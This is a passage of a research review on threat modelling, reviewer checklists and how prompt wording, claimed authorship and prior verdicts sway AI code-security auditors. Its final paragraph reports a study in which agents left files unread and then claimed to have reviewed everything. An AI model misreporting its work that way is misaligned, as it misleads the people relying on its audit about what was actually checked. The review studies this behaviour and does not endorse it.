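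The novices were also faster, finding almost 6 correct threats per hour compared with about 3. They seldom stopped to discuss whether an attack was feasible. However, only 29% of their correct threats were high-priority, compared with 48% at the truck manufacturer. These figures are only loosely comparable because the companies analysed different systems, but they are a reason not to judge a method by how many threats students can list with it.

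### Where the true threats came from

The experiments that measured precision used quite different standards of truth. Where a study compared two methods, the table gives STRIDE per element first.

| Study | Participants | Precision | Recall | How the researchers identified true threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students | 81% | 36% | Two experts chose the applicable entries from the students' own catalogue |
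| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students | 76% | 31% | The same procedure, with one expert marking the reports |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 students | 60% and 60% | 62% and 49% | One researcher made a list for each team's diagram |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | 40% and 43% | Not measured | The researchers merged the lists from the previous experiment |
| Tuma and colleagues, truck manufacturer | 7 practitioners | 44% and 100% | Not measured | One researcher judged each reported threat, consulting company experts when unsure |
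| Tuma and colleagues, autonomous driving company | 6 practitioners | 77% and 70% | Not measured | The same procedure |

Comparing recall within a row is safer than comparing it between rows, because the researchers marked both groups in a row the same way. The systems, the instructions and the lists all changed between the first experiment and Tuma and Scandariato's, so the higher recall in the later one doesn't show that students got better at STRIDE.

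All of these lists also came from people who knew STRIDE and used it to organise their marking, so the lists may omit the same threats that STRIDE misses. To test whether a method helps people find threats outside its own categories, researchers would need a list of true threats from another source, such as later attacks on the system.

### A method against no method

None of these experiments compared people using a method with people searching however they liked, so a recall of 36% could mean that STRIDE helped a great deal or that it made people find fewer threats.

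The closest evidence is a before-and-after comparison in the third year of Scandariato and colleagues' study. The four teams wrote security requirements for the publishing system before using STRIDE, then wrote a second set after their STRIDE analysis. The first set covered authentication (checking who someone is) and authorisation (deciding what they may do), and the teams had some guidance in writing it from a general framework for deriving requirements.

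The first set had gaps. The researchers had asked for authentication requirements, but all four teams assumed that some form of login existed. Their access rules covered creating and updating information but not deleting it. They also didn't consider that someone might use a faulty function to get around the rules.

After STRIDE, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, secure channels for sending them, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They often considered how the site could prove its identity to customers, whereas previously they had thought only about customers proving theirs to the site. They also added backup defences in case an access rule failed.

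This is encouraging, because the teams noticed things they had missed when working from a direct request. But this was their second attempt at the problem, after many more hours with the system, so they might have improved without STRIDE. The researchers call their observations preliminary. They compared only the requirements about authentication or authorisation, since the first request had covered nothing else. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out anything STRIDE revealed beyond the original request, and those findings matter most for seeing past the request's framing.

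Despite the improvement, some of the later requirements were about data stores when they should have been about the information itself. Scandariato and colleagues attribute this to the data flow diagrams. After drawing the system as boxes and arrows, the students began to think about security in those terms too.

*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) is a second before-and-after comparison, this time a field study with professionals. The researchers introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems and had not used a formal method before. The 25 participants included security engineers, analysts, support staff and IT leaders. They answered a baseline survey, had an hour of training and applied the method in individual sessions. The researchers surveyed them straight after the training, followed up at 30 days and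 analysed the results at 120 days.

The Center of Gravity method comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. It starts with what matters most to the organisation, so it is closer to eSTRIDE than to a full inventory of entry points. Any benefit from the method is evidence that thinking systematically about threats helps, but only indirect evidence for listing the whole attack surface first.

Participants said threat modelling was useful. TechBeacon reports that 23 of the 25 were still using the concepts in their daily work after 30 days, while the paper's abstract gives the number as 20. These reports show that busy professionals thought the method worth their time, but not that it made anyone better at finding threats. People whom researchers have just trained in a method may also be inclined to speak well of it.

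### From threats to real vulnerabilities

The New York study also included operational results. In the first four months, according to TechBeacon, Cyber Command blocked an additional 541 intrusion attempts, caught attempts to hijack five privileged accounts and found three server vulnerabilities. These results are much more concrete than survey answers. However, the intrusion attempts and hijackings are attacks that better defences stopped, and their number depends partly on how often attackers tried. Only the three server vulnerabilities are the kind of flaw a security audit looks for.

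The study didn't compare the department with a similar one that had no training, so nobody knows how many of the three the staff would have found anyway. It also doesn't report how many vulnerabilities remained.

The other experiments used designs rather than running code. The students in the STRIDE experiments worked from written descriptions and design diagrams, and the truck manufacturer's teams had a reference architecture and a few pages of text. A correct threat may therefore not correspond to a flaw in the finished program. On the recruitment site, "an applicant could read someone else's CV" would be a correct threat if the design didn't include a permission check, even if the programmer had added one. Conversely, the flaw in the preview program's old library probably wouldn't appear in a design document.

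After listing a threat, a person still has to decide whether it applies, find the code responsible, and read it correctly. Researchers have begun to study the first of these steps separately. For example, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) describes a pilot with 41 master's students for an experiment on deciding whether threats apply.

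## Do checklists make human reviewers see more or stop sooner?

A written list can point a reviewer to something they would have skipped, but it can also leave them feeling that nothing else needs checking. In the 1970s, psychologists measured something close to the second effect using a list of reasons why a car might not start.

### A list with branches missing

A fault tree sorts the ways a system could fail into categories, each on its own branch. In *Fault Trees* (2012, reprinted from 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein call these trees essential for evaluating how complex systems fail. They wanted to know how much people's estimates depend on which branches the tree shows.

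*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, in which three groups of college students saw a tree of problems that might delay a driver by at least a minute. One group saw all six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief. The second group's tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third group's tree lacked the other three. Every tree ended with a category called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays belonged in each category.

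Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 delays to "all other problems" and another 39 to starting, ignition and mischief. Students who never saw those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8 to "all other problems", but their figure only doubled. If it exactly doubled, the increase accounted for 7.8 of the 39 missing delays, or a fifth. They attributed the rest to the three branches they did see.

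A second study got the same result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place. Leaving out a branch could also make Schneier's safe look more secure, though in that case the effect came from the arithmetic.

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

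Any list of threats has the same weakness, since someone has to decide what to include. Slovic and colleagues point out that this takes educated intuition, however objective the finished tree looks. An auditor who divided 100 hours according to the students' estimates would set aside about 16 hours for everything not on the list, when the full tree implies 47.

The students were only estimating, though. If someone had asked them to search for missing causes, they might have thought of the ignition quickly. The experiment shows that people give too little weight to what a list leaves out. That is a good reason to expect them to search too little for what's missing, but the experiment didn't measure how people search.

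### Why "other" stayed small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations. They varied how believable the cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of.

Under the availability explanation, people judge something common when examples come easily to mind, and a missing branch brings none to mind. Another explanation is ambiguity. A student who thinks of a faulty ignition but can't find a branch for it might reasonably count it under "other engine problems", without having overlooked anything. Under the credibility explanation, people trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes.

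These explanations would call for different remedies in an audit. If the problem is availability, the reviewer needs prompting to think of further items. If it is credibility, telling the reviewer that the list is a rough draft should help. The students fell well short even after reading a warning of that sort, which is some evidence that credibility isn't the full explanation. The mechanics' results are evidence against ignorance, because mechanics know that ignitions fail, though they may not have thought of it at the right moment.

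Experts did better in later work. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, though they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. An experienced security reviewer is probably harder to mislead with a short list than a novice is, but not immune.

### Checklists in software inspection

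Software engineers used checklists long before AI security audits. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* describes a traditional inspection, in which several reviewers separately search a document for faults and then pool their findings at a meeting with its author. Reviewers usually work either ad hoc, meaning without particular guidance, or with a checklist. Porter and Votta object that both approaches leave reviewers relying on nonsystematic techniques.

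A checklist typically tells a reviewer what to look for but not how to look for it. "Does the site check permissions?" is a good question to ask of the recruitment site, but the reviewer still has to work out which pages serve files, who can call those pages, and whether every route checks permissions.

Experiments comparing the two approaches disagree. *Less is More* summarises several of them:

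- Porter and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of defects that reviewers detected in software requirements, and neither did Lanubile and Visaggio.
- Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference in efficiency among students who worked in a distributed environment.
- Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist detected more issues and reported 50% fewer false positives.
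- Rong and colleagues found evidence that checklists help guide students through code reviews.

The most interesting of these results is that false positives halved. If the checklist had only made the undergraduates readier to complain, false positives would have risen, so they seem to have become better at telling good code from bad. However, this is only one experiment with students, and checklists can differ greatly in quality from one study to another, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

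These experiments also mostly concern ordinary defects, and the older ones concern formal inspections. Reviewers today usually look at one change at a time, on their own schedule, in a web tool. *Less is More* warns that findings from formal inspections don't carry over seamlessly.

### An instruction and a checklist, tested separately

*Less is More* is the most useful experiment here because it separates the effect of a security checklist from the effect of learning that somebody cares about security. A reviewer who receives a checklist usually gets both, so either could be the reason if they find more vulnerabilities.

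The researchers randomly divided their 150 participants into four groups. One group got no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third group got the same instructions and a 22-item checklist, which the researchers cut down from OWASP's list of 78. The fourth group's checklist had only seven items, all relevant to the code under review. Participants with a checklist had to answer each item with yes, no or irrelevant, and the review tool warned them about any they left unanswered.

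Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users for a web service. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

| Group | Participants | Found the leaking error message | Found the weak algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
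| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction alone roughly tripled detection of the weak algorithm, from 21% to 61%, and raised detection of the leaking message from 3% to 46%. Only one person in the group without the instruction found the leaking message, so the exact size of the second increase means little. The published figure of "eight times more likely" is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it), not of percentages.

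Naiakshina and colleagues saw something similar when people wrote code instead of reviewing it. They gave 40 computer science students a task that involved storing passwords. None of the 20 whose instructions didn't mention security stored them securely, while 12 of the 20 asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

Adding a checklist to the instruction barely changed detection. Detection of the leaking message stayed at 46% with either list. Detection of the weak algorithm was four points lower with the long list and seven points higher with the short one, but neither difference was statistically significant. About half the participants missed the leaking message, so detection had room to improve.

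I would not read this as proof that checklists are useless. With about 40 people in a group, chance can easily produce a gap of 15 or 20 points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. The researchers calculated how many participants they needed to detect the effect of the instruction, and only 117 people were left for the comparison between the instruction and the checklists.

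The short list had conditions about as favourable as any real audit could offer, because whoever wrote it knew which flaws were in the code. Even so, 22 of the 41 people who used it missed the leaking message.

### Why a pointer wasn't enough

Participants who had a checklist and still missed the leaking message mostly blamed a lack of attention, or said they had been concentrating on something unrelated to security. Those who missed the weak algorithm mostly said they didn't know enough. One participant considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice.

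That last person misjudged code they had read, like the auditor who accepted the recruitment site's size limit. A checklist item can supply the missing knowledge only if it lists the weak algorithms. Four people who found the flaw complained that their checklist wasn't specific enough.

In an earlier experiment that *Less is More* builds on, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. The researchers then told those who had missed the problem that a vulnerability was there, which is a stronger hint than any checklist gives. A significant portion found it on the second attempt, but 60 participants still could not. Developers did better when the code made a possible attack visible, which suggests that some of them needed help imagining the attack more than they needed a reminder to look.

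### Stopping too soon

Premature closure means settling on an answer before considering the alternatives. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) studied it in people's explanations of events. They proposed that people analyse an event until they have just enough causes to explain it, then ignore or dismiss any others. The tendency weakened when participants were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting of other causes.

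In another series of experiments, Shaklee and Fischhoff distinguished three ways of searching. In a parallel search, a person gathers information about every possible cause before judging any of them. In a serial search, the person settles the role of one cause before turning to the next. In a truncated search, the person stops after settling the role of one cause. Enumeration-first review is meant to make auditors search roughly in parallel and, above all, to keep them from truncating the search.

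The comparison is limited because one cause may be enough to explain why a car won't start, but finding one vulnerability is no reason to think a program has no others. Premature closure seems more likely within a single item. The auditor of the recruitment site accepted the size limit as a sufficient explanation of why the file store was safe and asked no further questions about it.

Reviewers could also stop after their first find. Of the 92 participants in *Less is More* who found a vulnerability, 43 found both vulnerabilities and 49 found only one. In the group without security instructions, eight people found one, but nobody found both. The researchers worried that some people had stopped looking after finding one, so they reran the analysis as if everyone who found one had found both. The instruction still had a significant effect. This supports the main result, but it doesn't show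 how many people stopped early.

A checklist might create a third stopping point, when the reviewer ticks the last item. The security evidence on this is thin. If ticking boxes had made people stop much sooner, the groups with checklists should have found fewer flaws than the group with only the instruction, and they didn't. But both flaws were on the lists, so a reviewer who stopped after the last item would still have had a fair chance of finding everything. Only a flaw that the lists left out could show whether checklists make reviewers miss things by stopping early, and the code had been deliberately cleared of other problems.

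So the car experiment remains the better evidence that a complete-looking list is risky, though it concerns estimates about cars. The security review results fit a third, more mundane possibility, that a list of familiar vulnerabilities does little to help or hinder reviewers who already know they are looking for vulnerabilities. Fifteen of the participants who found the weak algorithm said the checklist hadn't helped because they already knew about that vulnerability. A few people read the list only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

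### What one reviewer misses and another finds

Individual reviewers miss a lot with or without a list. *Less is More* cites an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between them was probably in how willing they were to flag code rather than in skill.

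*Less is More* concludes from that experiment that manual review may be expensive because finding a vulnerability may take several reviewers. A reviewer with security instructions had a 46% chance of finding the leaking error message. If reviewers' misses were independent, that rate would give two reviewers a 71% chance of finding it between them, and three an 84% chance. Reviewers without the instructions had a 3% chance each, so it would take about 20 of them to match one reviewer who had the instructions.

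Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because reviewers share training and habits. Giving them all the same checklist could make their misses overlap more. A team could instead give each reviewer a different part of the list, or ask one of them to work without it. In the inspections Porter and Votta describe, reviewers search separately before they meet, which at least prevents one person's list from becoming everyone's before the search begins.

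### Where checklists have helped

Of the 76 people who had a checklist in *Less is More*, 32 found it helpful, although ten said they could have found the vulnerabilities without it. People most often said the checklist helped with the leaking message because it made them check the code again. One participant had missed the data going into the log, but went back after reading the relevant item. Radiologists benefited similarly from a second look at places where their eyes had lingered.

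People may also get more from a checklist while writing code. *Less is More* describes Smarjov's study of OWASP's checklist and HackerOne, a platform where outside hackers report flaws to companies. The hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when the checklist had not been followed during development. This is a correlation, and teams that fill in checklists may well be more careful in other ways. But a developer with a checklist can avoid a flaw altogether, which is easier than spotting it later in someone else's code.

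Garrison and Posey suggest that security checklists are particularly useful for guiding non-specialists through secure development. Brykczynski suggests that people are less likely to read through a long list. Neither point explains the seven-item list's poor result, since that list was short and was given mostly to ordinary software engineers.

Other people wrote all of these lists for the reviewers. Chong and colleagues had students write their own code review checklists, and found that they could anticipate defects and produce reasonably good lists for finding them. Writing a checklist is closer to enumeration-first review than using OWASP's is, because the writer has to think about the program. But the writer also decides what to leave off, and the mechanics barely noticed when half the branches were missing, even though they knew cars far better than most auditors know an unfamiliar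 program.

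## How much does the wording of the task change what an AI auditor reports?

In *Less is More*, telling people to look for security flaws helped them far more than giving them a checklist. An AI auditor's prompt often contains much more than an instruction to look for flaws. Review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit include the developer's title and description of a change alongside the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* tested whether statements about the author, the task and earlier results change a model's verdict when the code stays the same.

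### Thirteen prompts for the same code

The researchers tested eight language models, five open (two versions of Llama, plus DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral) and three commercial (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the developers' fixed version of each, all from the public benchmark PrimeVul. The models also judged 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples, all of them vulnerable, so these samples can show changes in recall but not in false alarms.

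One of the thirteen prompts was a neutral request for the model to review the code and decide whether it was safe or vulnerable. The other twelve formed six pairs, each with a reassuring and an alarming version.

| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author's security record | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer |
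| Author's general record | A long-time contributor of patches that improve efficiency | A first-time contributor with a rejected, inefficient patch elsewhere |
| Consequences | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach |
| Task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines |
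| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable |
| Earlier checks | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass |

The study takes its terms from psychology. The author statements test for a halo effect, where a good impression of someone in one respect affects unrelated judgements about them. The consequence and task wordings test for framing. The earlier results test for anchoring, where people's judgements stay close to the first information they receive. In a classic experiment, people who had seen the random number 65 estimated that 45% of African countries were in the United Nations, while those who had seen 10 estimated 25%.

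For each pair, the researchers calculated a recall gap by subtracting the model's recall under the reassuring wording from its recall under the alarming wording. They calculated a false positive gap the same way. Only a recall gap well above the false positive gap would suggest that the model was better at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms.

### Delays and breaches

The consequence wordings asked for the same review and differed only in which kind of mistake they warned about. These are the C and C++ results for two of the commercial models:

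| Model | Wording | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 | Reassuring | 69.05% | 67.05% | 50.68% |
| GPT 5.2 | Neutral | 90.09% | 85.98% | 51.11% |
| GPT 5.2 | Alarming | 90.53% | 88.74% | 50.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reassuring | 53.46% | 48.62% | 52.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Neutral | 73.10% | 63.45% | 53.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Alarming | 67.05% | 67.28% | 49.91% |

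GPT 5.2's recall gap was 21.48 points and its false positive gap was 21.69. Across 435 vulnerable and 435 non-vulnerable functions, the alarming wording led the model to flag about 93 more functions correctly and about 94 more incorrectly.

Random guessing would have done almost as well as the alarming wording. Under the reassuring wording, GPT 5.2 left about 278 functions unflagged, and 135 of them were vulnerable. Flagging 188 of those 278 at random would have caught 91 vulnerable functions on average, two fewer than the alarming wording caught.

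Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than random selection. Its recall gap was 13.59 points and its false positive gap was 18.66, so the alarming wording added about 59 real discoveries and 81 false alarms. Picking the same number of extra functions at random would have added about 67 real discoveries. Its recall was also six points lower under the alarming wording than under the neutral wording, and its false positive rate was four points higher.

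Half the functions were vulnerable, so flagging them at random would give a precision of about 50%. Both models' precision stayed within four percentage points of that under all three wordings. GPT 5.2's recall rose from 69% to 91% with the alarming brief, but mostly because it flagged more functions, so recall alone would overstate how much the auditor improved.

The other wordings gave much the same result. Across all 48 combinations of model and wording pair, a one-point increase in the recall gap went with a 0.994-point increase in the false positive gap (correlation 0.965). The researchers compare the wording to a volume knob, since it turns correct and false reports up or down together. In 14 of the 48 combinations, one of the wordings raised recall over the neutral baseline by more than it raised false positives, but never by more than 3.6 points and never in a commercial model.

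### Which wordings fell below neutral

For the consequence wordings, nearly all of the recall gap came from the reassuring wording suppressing detection rather than the alarming wording increasing it. Mentioning needless delays lowered recall by an average of 25.38 points from the neutral baseline, while mentioning a breach lowered it by only 0.23. The researchers suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with preventing breaches, whereas keeping development moving gives them a new reason to call code safe.

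Asking a model to verify compliance lowered recall by 3.51 points on average, while asking it to identify violations raised recall by 16.11. But asking for violations can also produce many false alarms. Given that task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 92% of the vulnerable functions and about 92% of the sound ones.

The researchers acknowledge that these two tasks aren't equivalent. An auditor can reasonably list more doubts when asked for violations than when asked for confirmation. The auditor also learns from the consequence wordings how serious each kind of mistake is, and a sensible human auditor might flag less after hearing that false alarms have serious consequences. So a change in willingness to flag isn't always irrational. But it isn't what the client of the recruitment site needs if the brief has led the auditor to overlook the missing permission check.

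### Authors and earlier verdicts

Statements about the code's author strongly affected the open models. Llama 3.3 found 39% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when the prompt credited them to an established contributor and 85% when it credited them to a newcomer. Its false positive rate also rose, from 35% to 80%. The statements described the author's record on efficiency and didn't mention security.

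Most of the effect of naming a security engineer or a junior developer came from trust in the engineer. In Mistral, DeepSeek and the two Llama models, naming the engineer lowered recall by 7 to 17 points compared with the neutral wording, while naming the junior developer raised it by at most 7 points.

The commercial models' results changed less, and sometimes in the opposite direction. GPT 5.2 caught 23 vulnerabilities only when told the security engineer had written the code, and 5 only when told the junior developer had. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts were 15 and 12. The researchers interpret Claude's small overall gap as two opposite effects that nearly cancel, but the gap wasn't statistically significant, and ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

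An earlier verdict had a larger effect on Claude. When an automated analysis had supposedly marked the code vulnerable instead of safe, its recall rose from 61% to 89% and its false positive rate from 51% to 84%. Saying only that the code had passed or failed some checks reduced the recall gap from 28 points to 10. GPT 5.2 again moved the other way, and its recall fell by nine points from neutral when the prompt said the code was vulnerable. (Whether models also defer to detailed output from real security tools is a separate question, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines.)

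To compare the three effects, the researchers divided each recall gap by the model's neutral recall. The average was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for halo. Framing was also the only effect that went in the expected direction in every model.

A junior author or a failed scan could be real evidence about the code, so reacting to either isn't necessarily a bias. The researchers reply that a closer look at sound code should find nothing, so false positives shouldn't rise. That is persuasive if the extra information makes the auditor look more closely, but less so if it only makes the auditor believe the code is more likely to be vulnerable. An auditor with that belief could reasonably flag code more readily, which would produce more false alarms even though it had learned nothing new from reading the code.

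### Flaws that need more reasoning

The researchers sorted the 14 most common types of flaw into two groups. Flaws in the first group, such as writing beyond the end of a buffer, often leave a recognisable pattern in the code. To find flaws in the second group, such as dividing by zero, the reader has to work out what values or states the program can reach.

| What varied | Average recall gap, flaws needing reasoning | Average recall gap, flaws with recognisable patterns |
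| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | 16.97 points | 8.58 points |
| Earlier result | 16.79 points | 10.47 points |
| Task | 23.23 points | 18.00 points |
| Consequences | 25.72 points | 24.81 points |

(The averages ignore the direction of each gap.)

One reason for the difference is that models already flagged most functions with recognisable flaws. With neutral wording, recall averaged over four models was about 91% for those flaws and 79% for flaws that required reasoning. Asking for violations raised recall by about 4 points for recognisable flaws and 11 points for the others. The researchers also think that code needing more reasoning leaves a model closer to undecided, so a hint about the author can change its verdict. The warning about delays was strong enough to lower recall almost equally for both groups.

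A model that flags a vulnerable function may not have found the real flaw. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral and junior-developer prompts, then flagged them when the prompt named the security engineer. Its explanation identified the real flaw in two of the nine, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. In one function, duplicate names in a file could crash the program, but GPT 5.2 instead reported a nonexistent problem with how the code stored memory addresses. That report still counted as a success when recall was calculated, although a developer who followed it would have left the real flaw in place.

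### What the test left out

Of the 144 recall gaps, 133 were statistically significant. The effects also held up when most of the tests were repeated three times on a smaller sample, where 37 of the 42 gaps had confidence intervals that excluded zero. But the test conditions were very different from those of a full audit.

Each model received one function at a time and could not run it, look up what calls it, or see whether another part of the program checks the input first. An agent auditing the recruitment site could follow the download page's code to see where permissions are checked, and might then depend less on hints in the brief. But it would also have to choose which files to open, and the brief could influence that choice in ways this study couldn't detect.

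The models had to keep their explanations to ten words, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have constrained the models' reasoning. Related work suggests that a higher limit wouldn't solve the problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave models up to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) to judge pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of 1,000 pairs and judged both correctly in 11%. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both in 53% and judged both correctly in 18%. Cutting GPT-5.2's limit to 1,024 tokens made no clear difference on the 90 pairs they compared.

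Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, so they can't say how wording affects these results. They found that 64 of 68 models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than expected by chance. They conclude that verdicts depend mostly on the text the two functions share.

This may explain why recall and false positives moved together so closely in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. If a model can barely tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version, any wording that makes it flag one will probably make it flag the other. Sound code in an ordinary project usually looks less like the vulnerable code than a fixed version does, so an alarming brief might cause fewer false alarms there. The paired test is still a good way to check whether an auditor notices that a flaw has been fixed, which clients need, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms a real audit would produce.

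### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones tested in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, and several later or stronger models appear harder to sway. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models whole files and found that mild suggestions barely moved the newer ones. When the prompt firmly asserted that the code was secure, Claude Opus 4.5 shifted least.

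The most recent evidence comes from ordinary code review. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six models whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, the models rejected 16.0% of the correct programs, up from 10.6% when it asked for a verdict alone. They already caught about 99% of the faulty programs, so detection had almost no room to improve.

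The effect was smaller in stronger models. The extra request raised false rejections by 7.8 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 but by 1.9 points in Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately. In these tests, the models checked for ordinary bugs against a written requirement, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar function is secure.

Some of the apparent false alarms were correct, as counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the study's tests. After Farrag corrected the labels, the false rejection rate fell to 5.9% with the extra request and 3.7% without it. PrimeVul's fixed functions could likewise contain flaws other than the one the developers repaired, so some of the false positives in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* may also be correct.

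Two other tests found no significant effect. In one that Farrag cites, Zhan and colleagues found that telling two AI judges the code had passed all its tests did not significantly change their judgements. *Trusting the Tool* reports that Thornton found no significant effect from deliberately misleading code comments on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. Tests this small could miss a modest effect, but the results suggest that a model can ignore some kinds of reassurance.

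### Agents with the whole program

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts given to agents that could read all the code of a WordPress plugin, an add-on for a popular website system. They used four plugins, each with one known vulnerability, and ran six models three times with each of five prompts. One prompt was little more than "Find vuln." Two gave a role and a general task, one briefly and one with a detailed four-step workflow. The other two were the same except that they named the type of flaw in the plugin.

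Naming the type of flaw generally improved detection, while more elaborate instructions had little effect overall. Claude Opus 4.6, which found the known flaw in 63% of its runs, and the Qwen models also reported fewer findings when the prompt named the type. This doesn't look like a greater willingness to flag flaws, which would have produced more findings. But Neef and colleagues could not check all of the more than 1,600 findings, so they have no false positive rate.

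The hint was also always right. Neef and colleagues suggest repeating the prompt for each of the most common types of flaw, so that nobody needs to know the answer in advance. They didn't test this, and each wrong guess would require another run and might produce more false alarms. They also counted only the known vulnerability in each plugin, so an agent's score would not have dropped if a narrow prompt made it miss other flaws.

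Repeated runs with the same plugin and prompt also often disagreed. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs or missed it in all three for 85% of plugin and prompt combinations, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for the two Qwen models. A team that tries two prompts once each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) asked AI reviewers to act as penetration testers and list weaknesses before deciding. This reduced misses in all five set-ups, though a lower miss rate alone could mean that the reviewers were more willing to flag problems.

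Some context helps agents find real flaws. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), agents found 40.83% of the target vulnerabilities when they could see which software they were examining and 21.25% when the researchers had disguised it. A discovery counted only if it passed an automatic test for the specific flaw, so flagging more code would not have raised the score. Part of the benefit probably came from memory. On one program, Claude Sonnet recalled a detail of the program's interface before confirming the flaw. An agent auditing a private codebase would have no such knowledge.

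No wording helped the models find the known vulnerability in one of the WordPress plugins, even when it named the exact type of flaw. The six models missed it in all 90 attempts. The plugin first made the user's input safe to display and then altered it in a way that undid the protection. Neef and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models that had analysed the right lines saw the first step and concluded that an attack was impossible.

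## Where do AI auditors of whole codebases miss flaws?

The models that failed on the WordPress plugin had reached the right lines but misjudged them. In a larger codebase, an agent may never open the file that contains the flaw, or may open it and overlook the relevant line. How often each failure happens matters because a list of the attack surface is more likely to help with unexamined code than with misjudged code.

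### How an agent explores a repository

A repository is the full set of files in a software project. An agent explores it by running commands that list folders, search every file for a word, or print part of a file. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) logged the commands that one model ran in three harnesses. Reading files was the most common action. The model listed folders mostly in its first few turns but kept searching throughout.

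An agent auditing the recruitment site might search for "download", open the download page and hypothesize that one applicant could read another's CV. It would then trace the request from the entry point, where the site receives it, to the sensitive operation, where the site sends the file. If it found a permission check on the way, it would have to work out whether the check covered the requested CV. If it found none, it would still have to rule out a check elsewhere, perhaps in code that runs before every page.

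Searching only works if the agent has some idea what to search for. A search for "upload" would miss the preview program if its code never used the word. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that agents typically look for a starting point, such as a place where untrusted data comes in, and analyse the code from there. If the agent doesn't recognise a starting point, it never follows the data that enters there.

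### How much of the code agents read

In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors*, Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 audit 19 C and C++ projects with 108 known vulnerabilities. Without special guidance, the agent typically read 12 to 17 files, whatever the size of the project. That was 54% of the files in projects with fewer than 100 files, 11% in projects with 100 to 1,000, and 0.2% in projects with more than 5,000.

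The agent's reports named the right file for 57 of the 108 vulnerabilities and the right function for 22. Three AI judges decided that, on average, the reports described the actual flaw for only about 12 of those 22. The agent didn't name the right function for any of the 15 vulnerabilities in the very large projects.

Agents also skip files when they have plenty of room to read them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and only 2,253 lines. Each of the commercial models could fit all of any task's files in its context at once. Agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and in more than half of those runs they explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything.

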